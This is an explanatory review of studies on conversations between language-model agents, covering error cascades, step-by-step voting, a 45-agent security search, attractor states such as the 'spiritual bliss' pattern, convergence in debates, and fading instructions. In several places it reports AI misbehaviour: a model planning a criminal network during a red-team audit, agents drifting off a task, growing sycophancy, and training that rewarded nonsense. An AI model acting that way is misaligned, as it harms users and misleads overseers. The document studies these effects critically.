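A smaller experiment with the models in other orders helps to separate these explanations. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, its answers scored 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two, compared with an average of 0.418 when it wrote first. This drop is a little more than half of the headline fall, so reading the other models' answers does seem to help. A single model that revised its own answer lowered its score only to 0.371. GPT-5.3's factual accuracy was nearly the same in last place (0.789 or 0.791) as in first (0.792), so the loss of true detail in the main cascades may be due more to LLaMA-3-70B than to revision in general.

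Other features of the experiment make its results hard to extend to long unsupervised exchanges. Every agent could see the original question, unlike the models in the translation chains that turned a lorry into a small car. Another language model determined part of the error score and may have favoured cautious wording. The chain also had only three agents. Jamshidi and colleagues describe chains of five and seven agents, and cascades with deliberately inserted errors, but they report no results for either, so it is unknown whether the improvement would continue, level off or reverse in longer chains.

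In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar did insert errors into pipelines with no checks between stages. A false number from the first stage was used in a calculation, then in a written account, and finally in an approved conclusion. The chance that an error went undetected was 24.6 per cent at the first handover and 48.3 per cent at the second. Each stage turned the material into something new, which probably made the original mistake harder to spot. In Jamshidi and colleagues' study, a bad claim stayed recognisable because all the agents worked on an answer to the same question.

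### A million moves without an error

One way to stop an error from changing form is to catch it before the next agent receives it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this by holding a vote at every step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. If a model got 1 per cent of moves wrong and nothing repaired them, LeCun's formula would put its chance of finishing without an error at a decimal point followed by more than 4,500 zeros.

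In this system, each agent makes a single move. Its context contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it replies with the next move and the resulting position. The program asks for the same move several times, until one reply has k more votes than any other. Only the winning reply goes on to the next agent. If p is the chance that a single reply is right and s is the number of steps, then

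P(no errors) = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

The formula assumes that replies are independent and, as the worst case, that all the wrong replies to a step are the same. If 1 per cent of replies are wrong, as before, the chance of an error-free run is about 34 per cent with a required lead of three votes and about 99 per cent with a lead of four. The extra vote makes so much difference because it cuts the risk at every step by a factor of 99. The lead needed for a given reliability therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need only a few more votes per step than short ones.

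Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with a required lead of three, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not write out long reasoning. The model made every move correctly.

The assumption of independence was not quite true. The model was much more likely than usual to err on a few moves, for no obvious reason, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. The researchers had noticed that very long or badly formatted replies often contained confused reasoning, so the program threw these away and asked the model again. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two replies were both wrong.

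Voting can make such shared errors worse. If 60 per cent of replies to some step contain the same mistake, a single reply is right 40 per cent of the time, but a vote that requires a lead of three is right only 23 per cent of the time. More votes would lower that figure further. Copies of one model are the most likely to share a mistake, but different models may share some too.

The method also needs replies that a program can compare. Two agents that both move the smallest disk to the third peg have given the same answer. If each agent had to plan 100 moves, most replies would contain a mistake, even at an error rate of 1 per cent per move, and the mistakes would occur in many different places. The program would need far more replies before one answer pulled ahead, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent. Even good answers rarely match when they are written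 in ordinary prose. Two nursery agents could write equally sound letters about apple trees with hardly a sentence in common. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model would also make mistakes.

The agents also received the winning strategy in advance, so the experiment tested their ability to follow a plan rather than find one. In a preliminary extension, agents also voted on how to split up a task, and Meyerson and colleagues report promising results on multiplying large numbers. The clear success so far is on a puzzle that a short conventional program could solve, but it does show that a small error rate per step need not ruin a very long task. Because the agents that voted on a move never saw each other's replies, the result supports comparing separate answers, as Choi and colleagues recommend, but provides little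 evidence about conversation.

### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Voting is a poor way to find security flaws in software, because two agents can search the same code and find different real flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, a computer each and a shared forum, and had them look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Instead of voting, the agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

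With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens, and agents working independently found 21 while producing 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only certain core parts of each project, and about half of the team's findings lay elsewhere. Within those core parts, the two methods found roughly the same number of flaws per token.

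The team missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite its much larger budget. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the two methods seem to complement each other. Members of the team built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this sort of coordination to prevail in future.

The task suited teamwork. The agents did not build on each other's findings, so when one overlooked a flaw, the others' work was unaffected. A reviewer can also often test a reported flaw by running the code, which provides evidence from outside the conversation. Anthropic does not say how many false reports the reviewers and the arbiter rejected, so it is unclear how much of the team's gain came from correcting errors and how much from sharing tools and choosing where to search.

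## The case that conversations settle into fixed patterns

The agents that searched for security flaws had a task and could test their findings by running code. When models have neither a task nor a way to test what they say, their conversations often end up similar, however they start. In LeCun's tree, a text that has left the correct answers could be on any of an enormous number of branches. If conversations have attractors, most of those branches end in similar text. The plateau that Kong and colleagues found in their 1,000-round conversations would be consistent with this.

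Attractors would also change what happens to errors. Once the conversation has moved on to gratitude, the models can't keep building on a false claim about apple trees, but nobody will correct it either, and the customer still won't have received a tree.

### From an insult to a eulogy

Perez and colleagues took their method from research on human culture, where an attractor is a form that a story or custom tends to take as people pass it on. One of their starting texts is an angry online comment by a Vietnam veteran, replying to someone who had accused the veteran of lying and sneered at the veteran's service. The veteran insists that the two are not friends.

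After GPT-3.5 had rephrased this comment 50 times, the result was a short, fairly polite message ending a friendship over the remarks about Vietnam. The complaint was still there, but the friendship had been added along the way. With an instruction to take inspiration from the text, the chain ended in a small essay on empathy and authentic relationships. With an instruction to continue the text, it ended in a farewell to a dead friend: "You may be gone, but you will never be forgotten."

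Perez and colleagues ran five chains from each of 20 texts, for six models and three instructions, which makes 1,800 chains. They measured four properties at every step:

- toxicity, a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text is rude or disrespectful
- positivity, a score from −1 to 1 based on the emotional ratings of words
- difficulty, the years of schooling a reader would need, estimated from long words and long sentences
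- length in characters

Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero with every model. Positivity changed little when models rephrased text, but shifted more when they had greater freedom. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer.

The first rewrite was a poor guide to later ones. In most cases, the texts differed more from those of the first step as the chain went on. For example, when the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's versions were less toxic than Llama-3-8B's after one step, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine.

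### A formula for attractors

To find out where the chains were heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 100 chains for each model and instruction, separately for each property:

final = I + s × initial

Here "initial" is the value in the human text, "final" is the value after 50 rewritings, I is the intercept and s is the slope. If a text starts at a value x that the chain leaves unchanged, then x = I + s × x, which gives the fixed point

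x = I / (1 − s)

Subtracting this from the fitted line gives

final − x = s × (initial − x)

Each block of 50 rewritings therefore multiplies a text's distance from the fixed point by s. After k blocks, the distance is s^k times its starting value, so it shrinks towards zero if s is between −1 and 1. The fixed point is the attractor's position, and 1 − s is the attractor's strength. The chain preserves every difference between the starting texts when the strength is 0, and the final value doesn't depend on the starting value when the strength is 1.

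Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fit for length gives I = 600 characters and s = 0.4. The fixed point is 600 / 0.6 = 1,000 characters, and the strength is 0.6. A text of 3,000 characters would shrink to 1,800 after 50 rewritings and to 1,320 after another 50. A text of 200 characters would grow to 680 and then to 872.

For every combination of model, instruction and property, the fitted line had a fixed point that chains would approach. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, a difference of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Since these instructions differ in more than the freedom they allow, Perez and colleagues also asked Llama-3-8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Allowing larger changes strengthened attraction for every property except length. Toxicity had the strongest attractors of any property, about 0.2 to 0.5 stronger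 than those for length.

The name "strength" is a little misleading, because it measures how little a chain's final text depends on its starting text, not how similar the final texts are to one another. If a chain produced texts of random length, the slope would be about zero and the strength about 1, even though the texts would have nothing in common. This may explain the odd result that raising the temperature, which adds randomness, made Llama-3-8B's attractors stronger when the model rephrased texts or took inspiration from them. More randomness weakens the link with the original text, so the measured strength can rise even if the final texts are no more alike.

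A fixed point can also lie where few texts end up. With both Llama models, the positivity scores split into two clusters, and a straight-line fit can put the attractor in the gap between them. Toxicity is the most convincing case because the final texts' toxicity scores clustered near zero.

The formula also assumes that the next 50 rewritings would work like the first 50, even though they would start from a model's text rather than a human's. Perez and colleagues checked the formula by estimating the fixed points from the first ten steps alone and comparing them with the texts after 50. Judged by eye, the predictions looked about right. They also left one kind of collapse out of the main analysis because it would have distorted the results for length. When asked to continue a text, Mistral-7B sometimes wrote extremely long strings of hashtags.

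### Stuck on a phrase

The loops that Maiti and colleagues recorded are the most literal fixed patterns. Their two base models started from a seed sentence with no instructions, and each model received only the other's latest message. The 50 seeds came in equal numbers from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and GPT-4o, and loops followed seeds from every source. Some of the 35 loops began early and others only near the end. Once a phrase started to repeat, the models generally copied each other for the rest of the conversation.

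When each model sees only the last message, the two can get stuck in a repeating pattern. A model that receives the same text again has the same chance of each reply as before, because it has no record of having seen that text. Suppose each model repeats a certain message 98 per cent of the time. Once that message appears, the two will produce about 50 copies on average before one of them writes something else, which is the length of a whole conversation in this experiment.

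The lack of chat training and the 50-token cap probably made such traps more common. A base model that receives a list of local shops cut off in the middle will probably continue the list.

Fifteen conversations never fell into a loop, but some of them drifted far from the seed, occasionally jumping suddenly to computer code, a list or a run of numbers.

A loop is also weaker evidence for attractors than it seems. One conversation could get stuck on shops and another on football scores, and both would count as loops. The stronger claim is that conversations with different beginnings converge on the same topic.

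### Gratitude, Sanskrit and silence

The best-known evidence for that claim comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the tests the company ran on the model. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom."

In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and their language became spiritual or poetic. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or empty space in place of text. Anthropic gave the figure of 90 to 100 per cent only for the discussion of consciousness, though later accounts sometimes give 90 per cent as the rate for the whole progression.

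Anthropic called the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not trained the model to produce it. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. "Eternal" appeared in all but one. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they had not reached the spiritual phase. This model may have entered that phase when it had nothing more to say but couldn't end the conversation.

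The pattern also appeared in Anthropic's automated tests of the model's behaviour, in which the model had a particular task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13 per cent of these conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and the model began by planning a criminal network with hidden servers and laundered cryptocurrency but ended with a poem about a gateless gate. The drift was welcome in this case because the task was harmful, but an agent could presumably abandon a legitimate job in the same way.

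### The bliss goes, the endings stay

Anthropic repeated the experiment on seven models for its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of the results, 32 per cent of the conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 ended in the bliss state, but none did from the 4.5 models onward.

Other endings replaced it. About 65 per cent of Haiku 4.5's conversations dwindled to single emojis, as did 66 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's and 57 per cent of Opus 4.6's. Mythos Preview usually remained coherent, but 55 per cent of its conversations ended in circular discussion of why the two copies could not stop talking.

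The most common topic also varied between models. For Sonnet 4 it was consciousness, at about 72 per cent of conversations. For Opus 4.6 it was whether the copies' words were sincere or a performance (46 per cent), and for Mythos Preview it was uncertainty (about half). The new figure for consciousness in Opus 4's conversations was about 35 per cent, lower than in the earlier card. The later analysis probably gave each conversation a single main topic, while the earlier one counted every conversation that explored the subject.

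So the content of the attractor changed within a few versions of the same model family, but conversations still tended to end in some repetitive state. A monitor built to detect Sanskrit and spirals would have missed nearly all the newer endings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has no separate section on self-conversation.

### Engineers, word salad and long goodbyes

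Models from other developers seem to settle into patterns of their own. In early 2026, a researcher posted on an online forum an informal comparison of 30-turn self-conversations started from five open-ended prompts. Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design technical systems together, while copies of Grok 4.1 Fast escalated into strings of invented cosmic vocabulary. Claude Opus 4.5 talked about self-awareness but got stuck less than the others.

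GPT-5.2's habit was hard to prevent. When the researcher asked the copies to talk about climbing, the conversation started normally but still ended in a loop. A system prompt that forbade designing systems worked for a while, but by turn 22 the copies had produced a branching decision procedure. When the researcher combined the topic and the ban, three runs stayed on climbing, but the copies ended up analysing what can go wrong on a climb much as they would normally analyse a software protocol. A reader's friend who knew about climbing thought the conversation sounded like two people who had read a lot about it but never done it.

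Not every model's conversations ended in a recognisable way. The finished versions of OLMo 3, a family of open models, discussed a wide range of subjects and had no distinctive theme, though some of their conversations got stuck in long exchanges of goodbyes, each worded a little differently.

Five prompts per model is a small sample, and the descriptions depend on one person's reading of the transcripts. Like Anthropic's, the prompts also had a dreamy tone ("Go wherever feels right"), which may have encouraged spiritual or philosophical replies. The climbing experiment suggests that tone isn't the whole explanation, at least for GPT-5.2.

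### When the partners differ

Most of these conversations were between copies of one model, whereas working systems often combine several. Perez and colleagues ran some chains in which Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B took turns. The attractor of a mixed chain often, but not always, lay between the attractors of the two models on their own.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied mixed pairs in more detail. They had models debate 20 topics, from the death penalty to Pokémon Go, for 20 turns, with one agent instructed to support a position and the other to oppose it. They paired each model with a copy of itself and also ran 17 pairings of different models. They turned every reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so that they could compare debates on different topics, such as zoos and corporate tax, by manner instead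 of subject.

In the self-conversations, the models started close together and then moved apart, each towards its own region. This also happened when both agents had a neutral role, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions.

How distinct these regions are is harder to say. Ko and Geiping score a model A by taking the average squared distance between its final replies and those of its nearest neighbour B, then dividing by the spread of A's own replies. Scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and they treat any score above one as a sign of separation. But a little algebra shows that the score can be rewritten as

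score = 1 + (W(B) + d²) / W(A)

where W is the spread of each model's replies (the average squared distance from their centre) and d is the distance between the two centres. The score is therefore above one whatever the data look like, and two models with identical replies would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than that.

Better evidence comes from a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares each reply's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. When Ko and Geiping grouped the final replies by model, the score was 0.066, which is above chance but very weak. For five of the eight models, replies on different topics were more spread out at the end of the debates than at the start. The models seem to have characteristic ways of ending a debate, but these are loose tendencies, nothing like the 2,725 spirals.

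In mixed pairs, the two models usually ended up closer together than their self-conversations had. Ko and Geiping measure this as

contraction = 1 − (distance in the mixed debate) / (distance between the two self-conversations)

using the final replies. The average was 23.6 per cent. It reached 68 per cent for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart. Some contraction is unsurprising, since two agents in the same debate answer each other's points, whereas the comparison is between replies from two separate debates. The average probably overstates how much the models changed each other's habits.

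The models often influenced each other unequally. Ko and Geiping measured this by drawing a line from where a model ended up when it debated itself to where its partner ended up when it did the same. They then calculated how far along that line the model moved in the mixed debate, with 0 for no movement and 1 for the partner's position. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, at 0.27 on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67. GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner, GPT-4o mini, so its figure may reflect that partner as much as the model itself. Nemotron, a small model from Nvidia, had several partners and averaged 0.59.

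Some of this movement would be due to chance. If a model's conversation with itself happened to end unusually far from where its partner's did, another run would probably end closer, whichever model the partner was. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the figures themselves.

The most direct evidence that models influence each other comes from ratings of their messages rather than from embeddings. Ko and Geiping had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, rate every message for traits such as flattery and agreement, then compared each model's ratings in mixed debates with its ratings when it talked to itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, and its partners began to do so too. Flattery spread most from Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5. Because a model can pick up habits it would not have developed alone, it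 is difficult to predict how a mixed team will behave by testing each member separately.

Across the debates as a whole, agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last ones, on a scale from −1 to 1, even though one agent in each debate had instructions to oppose the other. Hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agents expressed more certainty as they challenged each other less. That would be a problem for a team that relied on discussion to catch mistakes, but these debates had no right answers, so they cannot show whether more errors would get through.

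The agents' agreement was partly in style rather than position. After every turn, each agent answered a questionnaire about its position. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral answers, and some GPT agents that were supposed to oppose a position came to support it. Grok 4.1's answers stayed extreme throughout, even in debates where its replies had come to resemble its opponent's.

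## Why conversations narrow: training, the partner or the closed loop

Conversations between models could narrow for at least three reasons. Developers train assistants to be helpful and agreeable, and two agreeable speakers may soon have nothing left to discuss. Each model may also pick up its partner's habits. Finally, the closed loop may be enough by itself, because without outside information each message can only rework earlier ones. Retraining could fix agreeableness and a different partner could fix copying, but only outside information would fix the closed loop.

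Most experiments put trained assistants together in a closed loop, so they can't separate the effects of training, the partner and the loop. Kong and colleagues tried hardest to separate them, and they favour the loop as the explanation.

### Six questions from Reddit

Kong and colleagues tested ten models under 73 conditions. Five of the models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each held three of the 1,000-round conversations described earlier. Most of the other tests lasted 200 rounds. The standard prompt told each agent that it existed "in an infinite space with no constraints or rules".

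To test whether people also stay close to where they started, the researchers took six open questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and gave them to groups of three agents. They kept 20,000 tokens of each discussion. The average distance between later passages and the first was 0.507 in the human threads and 0.367 in the models' discussions, and the humans moved further from the first passage on all six questions. The Vendi score, which estimates the variety of meanings in a sample, was 0.562 for the humans and 0.249 for the models.

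The comparison favors the human threads. Many Reddit users answer the question without responding to anyone else, so a thread can resemble a survey more than a conversation. The threads also had more contributors than the groups of agents. Adjusting for this difference reduced the gap in distance from 0.140 to 0.126 and the gap in Vendi scores from 0.313 to 0.225, but no adjustment can show what three people would have written.

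The gap in Vendi scores widened by only 0.040 between the first three tenths of the discussions and the last three tenths, so most of it was there early. This fits models that are narrow from the start better than models that narrow slowly as they talk. They could still have narrowed quickly, though, because the first three tenths contained at least 30 messages.

### Thirteen attempts to widen the conversation

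Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of change to make the conversations broader. For each, they measured how far a conversation moved from its start and how far apart separate conversations were under the same conditions. The table shows how five of the changes affected these distances, compared with the standard set-up.

| Change | Distance from the start | Distance between conversations |
|---|---|---|
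| Three different models together | −0.011 | −0.086 |
| Less sycophancy (Llama-3-8B) | +0.022 | +0.010 |
| Avoiding recent content (Llama-3-8B) | −0.034 | −0.106 |
| Unrelated text every 30 rounds (GPT-4-mini) | +0.052 | −0.017 |
| Training for diversity (Qwen-7B) | +0.403 | +0.259 |

Raising the temperature to 2 produced gibberish, as described earlier, and moderate settings did not reliably help either. DeepSeek-V3 moved furthest from its start at 1.2, by 0.062 more than at the standard 0.9, but that difference could be due to chance given the number of comparisons. GPT-5.6 Luna moved less at every other setting than at the standard one. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness from choosing each token, but separate conversations still differed because the agents had different names in each run, and even that small a difference can change a conversation's course.

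The mixed groups combined GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4. Late in the conversations, their diversity was 0.249. Groups of a single model had scored 0.346 for GPT-4-mini, 0.219 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.405 for Phi-4, an average of 0.323, so the mixed groups' diversity was close to that of DeepSeek-V3, the least diverse of the three. This might reflect the uneven influence between partners that Ko and Geiping found, but three conversations are too few to tell.

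Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. To reduce it, Kong and colleagues measured how Llama-3-8B's internal activity differed between answers that matched a user's opinion and answers that didn't, then shifted the activity in the opposite direction as the model wrote. This cut the model's preference for agreeable answers by almost 60 per cent on a separate test, but its conversations were no broader. The method was crude: when asked to agree that 2 + 2 = 4, the altered model began its answer with "No", then called the sum a mathematical fact. The result is evidence against simple agreement as the main cause of narrowing, at least in this small model, but it doesn't rule out other trained habits such as politeness or warmth.

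Training for diversity changed the measurements most, but it made the conversations worse. At each step, Qwen-7B wrote six possible replies, and the training rewarded those whose meaning was far from the last two rounds, the first three rounds and the other agents' current messages. The model learned to write nonsense, much of it variations on "next step" in a mixture of Chinese, English and computer code. Nonsense earned a high reward because it is far from ordinary conversation. Each run also developed its own nonsense, which increased the distance between runs. Most of the movement away from the start came early. When the researchers measured from the second ten rounds instead of the first, the gain fell from 0.403 to 0.094 and was no longer reliable.

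Some of the other changes were poor tests. One prompt gave the agents the roles of explorer, critic and "branch keeper" and told them to keep many research ideas alive. With this prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna's conversations moved less from their starting points and became much more alike. But the roles also gave every group the same subject, AI research, so these distances would have shrunk even if the agents had produced many good ideas.

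The researchers also tried two "uncensored" models, which hobbyists had trained to refuse less. These models had still been through chat training, and the researchers compared them with different models, not with censored versions of the same ones. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether assistant training causes narrowing.

No change reliably made the conversations broader while keeping them coherent, but with three runs per condition, the tests could easily have missed a useful effect. When Phi-4 ran in AutoGen, another framework for teams of agents, its distance from the start rose by 0.200. This is more than the gap between humans and models on the Reddit questions, although the two figures come from passages of different lengths. The true effect could have been between about −0.01 and 0.42, which includes zero, so the result counted as a failure.

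### How a model copies from its own conversation

The most detailed evidence for the loop comes from inside a network. These models are transformers, which contain many attention heads. When the model computes the next token, each head gives a weight to every token so far, and the weights add up to one. The head then passes on information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights.

An induction head is an attention head that has learned to copy. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If "tree" has usually followed "Bramley" in a conversation, an induction head raises the chance of "tree" the next time "Bramley" appears.

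Kong and colleagues looked for this copying in Llama-3-8B-Instruct as follows:

1. They gave the model a random string of tokens twice in a row. During the second copy, induction heads put their weight on the token that had come next in the first copy, which identified them.
2. They ran transcripts of conversations through the model and picked out tokens that had one usual continuation and some rarer ones.
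3. They compared the weights. The four strongest induction heads gave an average weight of 0.214 to the places with the usual continuation and 0.129 to places with a rarer one.
4. They compared the model's predictions. The usual continuation scored 3.92 higher on average than a rarer one, on the scale that the model converts into probabilities. This made it about e^3.92, or 50, times as likely.

The copying also grew slightly stronger as the conversations went on. This could make a conversation narrow by itself, since each repetition of a phrase gives the heads another place to copy from.

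However, induction heads also copy when a model reads human writing, and Kong and colleagues did not run the same test on the Reddit threads. Even without copying, a model would tend to give a word's usual continuation a higher probability than a rare one. A stronger experiment would be to disable these heads during a conversation and check whether it stays broader.

The researchers also identified the most common and the rarest words of the first 40 rounds. In the last ten rounds of a 200-round conversation, 92 per cent of the common words still appeared, but only 17 per cent of the rare ones did. Much of this difference would arise without any narrowing, because a word that occurs once in 40 rounds has only about a 22 per cent chance of appearing in any given ten, even at a constant rate of use.

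A test with file compression is more persuasive. A compression program shortens text by replacing repeated passages, so new text takes up less space if it resembles text the program has already processed. Late passages compressed better when the program was given the conversation's own history than when it was given that of another run with the same model, and this advantage grew over time. If training alone were pulling every run towards the same default, the other run's history should have become about as useful as the conversation's own.

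### One model, no partner

Kong and colleagues ran single agents for 200 rounds, each talking to itself with no partner to copy. The agents' distance from their starting point rose early and then levelled off, as it had in groups of three. For GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4, separate solo runs were also more alike than separate group conversations, so talking with other agents may have added variety. For DeepSeek-V3, the group conversations tended to be more alike.

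The levelling-off therefore doesn't seem to require a partner. But it is a weak sign of narrowing. The fall in the number of topics is better evidence, and it comes from groups of three.

Without long-term memory, GPT-4-mini's separate conversations became more alike, by 0.178. This doesn't fit the loop explanation well, because if a growing history causes narrowing, removing some of that history should reduce it. Perhaps the memory contained what was distinctive about each conversation, and without it the model fell back on its defaults.

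Repeated paraphrasing is the clearest example of a loop without a partner. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models paraphrased a sentence, then paraphrased the result, and so on for 15 rounds. One sentence was about the filibuster, a way of delaying votes in the US Senate. After several rounds, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in one version, "acts as a protection" in the next, and "serves as a safeguard" again in the one after that.

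To measure this, Wang and colleagues calculated how many characters one would have to change to turn each version into the one two steps earlier, as a fraction of the length:

periodicity = 1 − average distance(version i, version i − 2)

A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama-3-70B, which had one of the weaker cycles, scored 0.60.

The cycle makes sense because the model must change the wording but keep the meaning. If its most probable rewording of A is B, its most probable rewording of B is likely to be A. When the researchers also gave the model the previous version and required a text different from both, the cycle grew to three steps.

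Neither alternating between four models nor switching between four prompts broke the cycle. So the pattern doesn't depend on one model's quirks, although all of the models had similar training. Changing 5 per cent of the words to synonyms lowered periodicity only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

Part of the effect comes from the method. In the main experiment, the program generated ten paraphrases at each step and kept the most probable one. A procedure that nearly always turns the same text into the same paraphrase will eventually start repeating itself. Choosing among the paraphrases at random weakened the cycles. Paraphrasing also forbids new content, which a conversation allows, so the cycles show that wording can repeat in a loop but don't show that ideas must repeat too.

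Kong and colleagues also compare the loop to a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. If each state of a system depends only on the state before it, then

I(S(0); S(t)) ≤ I(S(0); S(t−1))

where I measures how much one state reveals about another. In a game of telephone, for example, players can lose information about the original message but can't recover it. The inequality is about memory of the start, however, and narrowing is about variety. A system could forget its start completely and still produce endless variety, because each random choice of a token adds something unpredictable. The conversations in this experiment actually stayed close to their start. Kong and colleagues are right to present the inequality only as an analogy.

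The analogy did lead them to a useful prediction. They fitted a curve that rises quickly and then flattens,

distance(t) = L × (1 − e^(−γ(t−1)))

to the first 50 rounds of each conversation, where L is the final level and γ the speed of approach. The curve predicted the average distance in the last 50 of 1,000 rounds with a typical error of 0.060. Someone running such a system could therefore get a rough idea early on of how far it will eventually move.

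### Fading instructions

A conversation may also narrow because the models lose what made them different. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, the instructions a developer places at the start of the context. One might have to reply in French and the other with lots of joy. At each round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question, and a short program scored the reply, for example by checking whether it was in French.

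Across 200 conversations, the models followed their own instructions less and less. They also began to follow their partner's instructions, which they had never seen, presumably by imitating its messages. The models still drifted when the partner had no special instructions.

Li and colleagues suspected that attention was the cause. In one attention head of a smaller LLaMA2 model, they tracked the share of attention weight on the system prompt. If the head spread its weight evenly over all tokens, this share would shrink with every new token. Instead it stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns, when the partner's messages arrived. This pattern fits the partner explanation better than a pure loop. But Li and colleagues showed only that attention and obedience fell together, and they called the causal link a hypothesis.

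The problem remains in newer models. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) lists later studies in which several kinds of model followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations on long coding sessions. Some drifted substantially from their usual assistant manner, and neither the developer nor the use of written reasoning predicted how much a model drifted. Compacting the context, a common way to shorten it, did not reliably restore that manner. The models had not written the transcripts they read, so a long context can change a model's manner without any feedback from its own output.

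### Borrowed grammar

People who talk to each other start to use similar sentence structures, and language models do too. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, created 17 agents with different styles and had every pair discuss what makes a day good. They ran all 136 conversations once with GPT-4o and once with Llama-3-8B.

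They broke the sentences into grammatical rules. For example, "gave the policeman a toy" uses a verb followed by two noun phrases. For each rule that an agent used in the second half of a conversation, they checked whether its partner had used it in the first half. They then repeated the check with a random speaker from another conversation in place of the partner. Because they counted only the partner's use of a rule, an agent that repeated itself would not appear to be adapting.

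For a rule of average frequency, the odds of a match were higher within the same conversation, by about 22 per cent for GPT-4o and 26 per cent for people in a collection of recorded phone calls. Llama-3-8B adapted more than GPT-4o or the people did.

In a second experiment, one pair of agents held more than 500 conversations, and their grammar became steadily more similar. This is weaker evidence of copying, because both agents could have been losing their assigned styles and returning to the same default. The first experiment largely avoids this problem, because a shared default would increase matches between different conversations as well as within them.

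Partners influence each other, but this alone is unlikely to explain narrowing. People adapt to their partners about as much as GPT-4o does, yet their phone calls don't usually end in loops. Kandra and colleagues also excluded 12 GPT-4o conversations because they had become repetitive, so their main result describes conversations that hadn't collapsed.

### The assistant and what lies beyond it

Training could cause narrowing by giving every agent the same character. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, the Phi-4 agents had complete freedom and no task, but their conversations settled around two kinds of content. Typical words in the first were "information", "clarity", "context" and "guidance", and in the second "feedback", "engagement" and "improvement". Both kinds appeared in all three runs. The agents seem to have kept behaving like assistants even though they had no one to assist.

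Models also kept their own styles. A program trained on shorter conversations could identify which of five models had written a round of text 97 per cent of the time, and its accuracy did not decline over 1,000 rounds. Late in the conversations, most models had become warmer in tone, while GPT-5.6 Luna had become more detached. These differences would be hard to explain if the loop alone determined where conversations ended up.

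In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the assistant character in three open-weight models. They had each model answer the same questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average internal activity in each role. They then subtracted the average over all roles from the activity of the model's ordinary assistant character. The difference is a direction in the model's internal activity, and a reply's position along it shows how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

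The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it when the subject was emotional problems or the nature of AI. Pushing some of the models far from the assistant end made them write in a mystical, poetic style.

This offers an explanation for the spiritual conversations between copies of Claude. Models drift when they discuss certain subjects, including their own existence, and this drift leads toward a mystical style. On this account, training holds the assistant character in place too loosely. Phi-4's endless talk of clarity and feedback suggests the opposite problem, a model that never leaves the assistant character. Training could plausibly cause both problems.

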